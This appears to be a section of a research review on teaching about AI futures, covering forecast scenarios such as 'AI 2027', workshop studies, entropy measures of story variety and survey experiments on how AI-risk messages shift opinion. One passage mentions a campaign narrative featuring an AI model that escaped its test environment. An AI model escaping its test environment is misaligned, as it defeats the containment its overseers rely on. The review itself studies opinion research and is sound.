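In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. A workshop leader could have told participants in February that events were running a third slower than the scenario, and in November that part of it was happening early.

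The forecasters changed their own predictions just as visibly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the winter and April. In August he gave an even chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029, and by November the whole team expected it in 2027. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's figures implied. Public updates with numbers are rarer than they should be, though the team is also evaluating its own forecasts here.

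The Centre's scenarios contradict one another, so some of their dates were bound to be wrong. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026, which METR's November measurements contradict. AI could still stall later, but not along the path the scenario describes. In Arms Race, China's companies stop publishing model weights during the second half of 2026, but the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) discusses that model as the leading downloadable one. Diplomacy depends on an incident in late 2027, so it is too early to judge.

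The Centre gave no likelihoods, so it has no obvious point at which to drop a scenario. A teacher who presents all five as equally open in 2027 would teach pupils to ignore two years of evidence. Teachers could instead use the scenario texts to give pupils practice in updating, which most foresight programs lack. Each pupil would spread 100 points over the five futures and a sixth option, "none of these", then read what has happened since April 2025 and spread the points again.

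### The same plot twice

"AI 2027" and the Centre's Arms Race look like two independent warnings until one reads them side by side.

| | AI 2027 | Arms Race |
|---|---|---|
| China pools its AI companies | Mid-2026 | Second half of 2026 |
| New site for the researchers | Beside the Tianwan nuclear plant | Near the Three Gorges Dam |
| American circle that knows the secret | 200 company researchers and 50 officials | 200 employees and officials |
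| Chinese spies' dilemma | Steal the model now, or wait for a better one | The same |
| The theft | February 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| American retaliation | Cyberattacks that do little damage | A cyberattack that costs China a month |

The two scenarios are alike because the teams were in contact. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on the Centre's drafts, and the Centre lists an earlier Kokotajlo scenario among its inspirations. Both texts appeared after months of these exchanges, so either team could have influenced the other. A reader who meets both will probably treat them as independent sources for the same plot. Neither team hides the connection, but the Centre names its experts in an appendix that few workshop participants are likely to read.

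Experts who talk to each other can share a used future as easily as anyone else, though they may share it because the evidence points that way. The theft of a valuable model, for example, is reasonable to expect. The test is whether the shared details come true. The pooling of China's companies has not visibly happened on the schedule given in either version, although a secret project would be hard to see. An organiser who wants contrast would do better with texts whose authors did not review each other's work. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) charts each scenario on six dimensions, such as capability, security and job displacement, so a class can quickly see where two futures differ.

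### What workshop participants produce

Researchers have collected many futures from workshops, but usually not to find out how varied they are. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers published between 2015 and early 2025, 21 of them mainly about AI. It identified five purposes: learning what people need and value, helping marginalised groups imagine technology, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating threats, and exploring reactions to a product before its launch. For most of these purposes, participants are a source of information for designers. Provoking ethical reflection comes closest to teaching, but a project can do this without testing whether anyone reasons better afterwards.

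Some of the same researchers have shown that lay people's stories can be coded. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, in *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), had 119 news readers, content creators and technology developers write scenarios about generative AI in the news, then sorted the effects the writers described. Because the researchers asked about harms, gloomy stories would not show that the writers were pessimists.

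The wording of the task also matters in the workshops on AI agents described in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026). In the first two workshops, 14 members of the public, including priests, journalists and retirees, completed a story that began with waking up to find that an AI agent had done something "extraordinary" or "awful". They then built models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings. In a later session, 43 officials, experts and people from industry and charities placed the resulting 14 designs on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and judged whether they would work.

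Schneiders and colleagues ask whether doom and utopia, the two views they see in the media, are the only options. But the opening line they gave participants offered something very close to those two. A future between them, in which an AI agent is slightly useful and nobody remembers who approved it, is harder to start a story about. The researchers also began with a talk on AI that included good and bad examples, and they acknowledge that it may have influenced participants. They report no theme counts, so readers can't tell from the paper how many participants wrote something else.

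Some differences appear only when people have to act on a shared vision, so counting visions alone would miss them. For *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) brought together leaders from several sectors to imagine a desirable future with open AI models and plan how to reach it. As participants turned their aspirations into actions, they disagreed over whether openness was a goal or only a means, whether to expand it or make existing access more meaningful, whether to require it always or only under certain conditions, and whether it was enough without good governance.

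The paper presents the method as a way to get beyond the narratives of large companies. That is plausible, but people who care about open models probably arrived with narratives that already differed from the companies'. Nobody asked them before the workshop to write down the futures they imagined, so the method's effect is unknown. None of these studies scored any of the four reasoning skills.

### Counting the plots

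Researchers could measure the variety of imagined AI futures with information-theoretic entropy. Suppose a teacher asks 40 pupils to write a story about AI in 2040, and two markers sort them by plot. Half are about robot revolts, a quarter are about AI fixing everything, an eighth are about lost jobs, and an eighth are about a tyrant who owns the AI.

Entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions, asked in the best order, needed to identify the plot of a story drawn at random. "Is it a revolt?" identifies the plot of half the stories. "Is it a rescue?" identifies another quarter, and a third question separates the remaining two plots. The average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 questions, or 1.75 bits. If the four plots were equally common, the average would be 2 questions. Since 2^1.75 is about 3.4, these 40 stories are as varied as if they were spread evenly over about 3.4 plots.

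Now suppose two classes of 40 start with this split and take different courses. The numbers are invented.

| Plot | Both classes before | Class A after | Class B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot revolt | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Technological rescue | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Lost jobs | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Tyrant with AI | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Slow handover of decisions | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.75 | 2.27 | 1.75 |
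| Equally common plots | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

Class A's stories became more varied. Class B's entropy did not change, but its most common story did. If the course materials were about tyrants, the pupils probably just picked up that plot from the course. Researchers therefore have to compare the stories with the course materials as well as with each other. With 40 stories each time, a change in entropy of up to about a third of a bit could easily be chance.

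The result also depends on who sorts the stories, because a marker who splits robot revolts into three types will find more variety than one who counts them as a single type. Two markers should sort the stories separately and report how often they agree beyond chance. Barnett and colleagues did this when they screened papers and reached .94, where 1 is perfect agreement, but a teenager's plot is harder to classify than a paper's topic.

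A class can also produce varied futures even if each pupil can imagine only one. Keeping several outcomes in view is an individual skill, so each pupil should write three futures, and the marker should count the different plots per pupil. Individual and group results can differ. In an experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024, readers gave higher ratings to stories whose writers had received ideas from a chatbot, but those stories were more alike than the ones people wrote unaided. Pupils who prepare for a futures workshop by asking the same chatbot may also write higher-rated but more similar futures.

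### A familiar story can still come true

More varied scenarios are not necessarily more accurate, and how much they should vary depends on the task. If a teacher asks for the most likely future and the evidence strongly favours one, well-informed pupils should all write the same story, and an entropy of zero would be a good result. If she asks for futures that could happen, their stories should differ. A measure of variety is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the wording of the task.

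People also can't refute a story by pointing out that it is old. Storytellers choose robot revolts because they make good films, which is not evidence for or against researchers' worries about losing control of AI. Similarly, people have predicted since the early factories that machines would end work, and so far people have found other work to do. A pupil who expects AI to be different should be able to say why, for example that it might learn the new jobs as quickly as people do. Without a reason, she is only repeating a stock story, even if it turns out to be correct.

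So the share of pupils who can give a reason for their story may be more informative than the number of plots. A course that taught pupils to name what their stories depend on and what would change their minds would improve their reasoning, even if every pupil kept her original story and the entropy did not change.

### Methods meant to break the habit

Causal layered analysis aims to uncover the assumptions behind a familiar story. Participants work down through four layers (headlines, systems, beliefs and metaphor), then change the metaphor and work back up to a different future. In both "AI 2027" and Arms Race, the headline is that China is some months behind. The system consists of chips, export controls and spies, and the belief supporting it is that a country is safe only if it leads. The metaphor is a race with a finish line and one winner.

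Suppose a group describes AI development as a shared mountain climb instead of a race, so that one climber's fall can pull down the others. In that picture, a country would feel safer if its rival's methods were sound, governments would build inspection systems, and a newspaper might report how many companies had passed inspection. Landemore and Tang make a similar change of metaphor with their stag hunt. Participants still have to ask whether either metaphor fits the facts.

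The method could fail by replacing one ready-made story with another, since the facilitator often suggests the new metaphor. Similarly, some participants in Turku adopted the laboratory's strange future as an ideal. The Danish students also used the four layers, but the organisers did not report which futures the students could describe. The Dutch geography test came closest to counting futures, since its markers recorded how many scenarios each student sketched, but not how many classmates sketched the same ones.

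Research on creativity gives some reason to expect the habit to be hard to break. When Thomas Ward asked students in the early 1990s to draw animals from another planet, most drew symmetrical creatures with eyes and limbs. In 1993 experiments, Steven Smith, Ward and Jay Schumacher showed some people a few examples before asking them to invent toys or creatures. Those people copied features of the examples, even when asked to make something as different as possible.

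Organisers of an AI workshop should therefore collect participants' own ideas about AI futures before the introductory talk, because telling them later to be original is unlikely to undo the influence of the talk's examples. To test the four layers, organisers could randomly assign half of the groups to work through them while the other half spends the same hour in ordinary discussion, then compare the futures that both halves describe a month later.

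## Survey experiments on how stories about AI change opinion

People who sign up for a class or workshop on AI already have views about it, and in the United States those views are mostly negative. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too quickly (76% against 54%), but similar shares of both parties, about eight in ten adults overall, wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

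Answers depend on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited their respondents at random. All five found more negative than positive views. In one of them, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran that survey, found that the concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI became far more capable over those three years.

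Poll results about extinction depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken some months earlier, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The two polls are compatible, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks has a 2% chance of happening. Some of the gap may also come from events between the polls, because warnings by AI company insiders reached the mainstream in early September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

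Opinion about AI differs between countries before people read any story about it. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports that 69% of British adults were concerned and 19% excited in December 2025. But a Gallup survey of 37 countries, described in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), found more optimism than concern overall. A frightening text would therefore confirm what many American pupils already feel but contradict what many pupils abroad feel.

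### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

The largest experiments on stories about AI tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions. The headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, depending on the group. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across the groups.

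The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as if one reader in four had moved up a full point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

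The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone may think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe but still consider one very unlikely, so Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. Their main results on catastrophe concern capability, so the clearest finding is that headlines persuaded some people that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is less clear whether readers also came to expect one.

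The evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms is weak. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The reported p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

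But a rating scale doesn't force people to choose between problems, since a worried person can rate every one a nine. Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so discussion of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this fifteen times. Of the six themes, jobs and children scored highest and extinction lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction might be less compelling because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with extinction. The test cannot separate these reasons from a simpler one, that respondents found those messages harder to believe.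 It also measured which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician, and a message that does so may concern a minor risk.

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing personal connection. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write scenarios in which a distant policy risk affected their own lives. The AI contributed structure and physical detail, and participants contributed a point of view and emotions. In both studies, the risks felt much closer afterwards, but attitudes changed less consistently. They changed less when the subject was science funding, possibly because people had already made up their minds about it. If so, opinions about AI in 2040 may be easier to change than opinions about AI and jobs, because fewer people have settled views about AI in 2040.

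### A warning in person

The strongest shift in opinion came from a talk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's objections for about 35, then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin was the moderator, so both people on stage also studied its effect.

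The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
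| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, but if changed answers had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split of 29 rises to 6 falls would almost never occur. The evening therefore probably changed opinions, or at least made people feel that a higher answer was expected. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results, and the title of the talk had presumably attracted an unusual crowd. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

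Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see the rise in both confidence and estimates as evidence that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could have the same effect, and people who read scenarios in the laboratory also became more confident without forecasting any better.

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well and people who hardly knew them gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known least gave the highest estimates. If the talk had just taught newcomers what the others already knew, we would expect the two groups' estimates to have stayed close. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to engage with the counterarguments, which would mean that newcomers heard both sides but mainly took in one. There were only ten experts, and they had rated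 their own expertise, so this result justifies no more than caution.

### Eleven arguments and one about music

A poll by AI Impacts, which researches the long-term effects of AI, comes closer to testing whether people respond to good reasons. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

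One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, though it came third from the bottom at raising their estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the dummy is a perfectly good argument that AI will make music. Some respondents may have been rating how well it supported that claim.

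In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, with an average rise of about 1.3%. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Each argument had only about 45 readers, perhaps nine of whom raised their estimate and seven of whom lowered it, so the ranking of the arguments is mostly noise. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1%" than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

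The result reversed when the survey included objections. In an early round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the rounds without objections, estimates rose overall.

The argument from expert opinion also lowered estimates, though it was meant to show that many experts take the danger seriously. It included 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Most respondents had started above that, with a median of 11%, and a commenter suggested that they were moving towards the experts' figure. That would be a sensible response to evidence, so how alarmed readers become is a poor measure of what they learned from a text.

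Experts' opinions may be harder to change. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly gave AI researchers one of four readings: a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older essay on dangerous technologies; an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future; or a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. The researchers rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the readings had similar effects, none of them statistically significant.

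Field thinks experts may hold settled worldviews and defend them. But only 87 of the 111 participants finished the reading section, about 22 per text, and with groups that small the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The scenario might have been noticeably more persuasive than the magazine article without the study detecting it.

### How to tell persuasion from learning

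A text can change a reader's estimate of the risk through its reasons and evidence, or through how the story is told and who tells it. Here, learning means a change that depends on the quality of the reasons, and persuasion means one that would have happened even with bad reasons. To separate them, researchers need both weak and strong arguments on each side. The table below uses invented numbers to show the change in a reader's estimate, in percentage points.

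| Text | Reader who responds to the telling | Reader who responds to the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument that the risk is high | +10 | +10 |
| Weak argument that the risk is high | +10 | 0 |
| Strong argument that the risk is low | −10 | −10 |
| Weak argument that the risk is low | −10 | 0 |

The two readers differ only on the weak arguments, so an experiment that gives everyone the best available material cannot show which kind of reader a person is. This is true even if an alarming text and a reassuring one move people in opposite directions, because people who have seen opposite halves of the evidence should disagree. It would look bad if they still disagreed after reading each other's texts. Opposite shifts are also more suspicious after two invented scenarios, which contain little evidence, than after two sets of facts.

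Real readers would fall somewhere between the two columns. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and a strong argument moves people 5 points more than a weak one, detecting that difference would take about 140 readers per text, or 560 for all four. An online survey could recruit that many in an afternoon. Researchers would also have to decide which arguments are weak, and worried and sceptical experts would disagree about many of them. It would be safer to use a weak argument that both camps reject, such as one whose conclusion doesn't follow or whose arithmetic is wrong.

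Researchers could also check whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. They would ask readers for probabilities on questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete by then, and compare their Brier scores with those of people who had read something else. As in the forecasting tournaments, the scores would measure accuracy about the speed of progress but not about extinction.

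The effect of the experts' 5% needs to be compared with that of a random number presented as random. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even one from a wheel of fortune, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in the 1970s. If the random number moved estimates as much as the experts' figure did, the shift would be due to anchoring, and readers would have learned nothing about expert opinion.

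Of the studies so far, only AI Impacts included a plainly irrelevant argument, and it had too few readers per argument to draw firm conclusions. Field's magazine article serves a similar purpose but also had too few readers. Hoes and Gilardi had plenty of readers, but their headlines did not vary in argument quality. In the Harvard study, everyone heard the same talk. Kestin and Soares, like AI Impacts, asked for probabilities before and after, which comes close to measuring the skill of updating on evidence, but neither had a way to determine what the right change would have been. None of the studies scored calibration or asked people to describe several outcomes and the assumptions behind them.

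### Two readings of a shift

On the sceptical reading, material about the future of AI mainly alarms or reassures people according to its slant. Several results fit this. The dummy argument did about as well as real ones, a list of objections reversed the direction of change, and the newcomers at Harvard ended up more worried than people who had known the arguments for years. Campaigners also choose material for its effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus groups' reactions to messages about AI risk and recommends a narrative that works with both conservatives and liberals. It starts with jobs and children, moves on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and ends with future catastrophes. *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post, treats raising concern about catastrophic risk through brief educational sessions as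 a success, but a misleading lesson could raise concern just as well as a good one.

The other reading is that people ought to worry more when they learn about a real danger. A doctor who tells patients about lung cancer may make them more afraid of smoking without manipulating them. Newcomers should also change their opinions more than people who already know the arguments, since they have more to learn. And Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had a fairly specific effect. If they had merely frightened people, ratings of unrelated harms should have risen too. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, about two thirds as much as the ratings of catastrophe, but by only 0.12 in the third, which was not significant after correction.

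The second reading is right that a shift in opinion proves nothing on its own. But it is a defence of good material, and the studies provide little evidence that readers can tell good material from bad, mostly because hardly anyone has tested this properly. Until someone does, organisers cannot count a change of opinion in either direction as learning.

No one knows how long these changes in opinion last. All of the AI studies that measured beliefs before and after did so in one sitting, and Hoes and Gilardi report no later survey. Stone tested five policy messages on British people, who rated them moment by moment from 0 to 100. Messages that offered hope without saying who was responsible did well at first but "collapsed on reflection".

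Research on other subjects suggests that some effects persist. Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces still influenced readers' views a month later, though less than at first. Jessica Nolan found in 2010 that people who watched the climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* knew more, worried more and were more willing to act afterwards, but did not necessarily act within the following month. Nolan's study is a useful model because it measured knowledge separately from worry.

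### Teaching with a single text

If a teacher assigns only "AI 2027", or only an article that calls the danger science fiction, some pupils will probably shift towards its view. The teacher can't tell from their opinions whether they understood the text. Pupils who already agreed with it may learn a lot without changing their opinions.

Adding a page of objections may not produce balance either. The people in AI Impacts' early round saw the objections last and without replies, and most of those who changed their views moved towards the objections. A commenter on the poll suggested answering each objection in turn, which would show readers how the argument develops instead of leaving them with the last side's case. Two safeguards suit both citizens' assemblies and classrooms: each side writes its own text, and half of the participants read the two texts in the opposite order.

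A teacher could measure the effect of a text by giving different texts to the two halves of a class. But with 30 pupils and the same spread of 15 points, she could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 15 points. Pooling ten classes would lower this to about 5 points.

Individual answers are more useful in a class of 30. Before the lesson, pupils would write down their estimate and their main reason for it. After reading, they would get four short arguments, a good one and a bad one for each side, and say how much each should change a reasonable person's mind. A pupil who thinks AI is likely to be disastrous but rejects a bad argument for that conclusion has learned something a frightening text could not have taught her. If she repeats the exercise a month later with four new arguments, the teacher can see whether she has retained what she learned.
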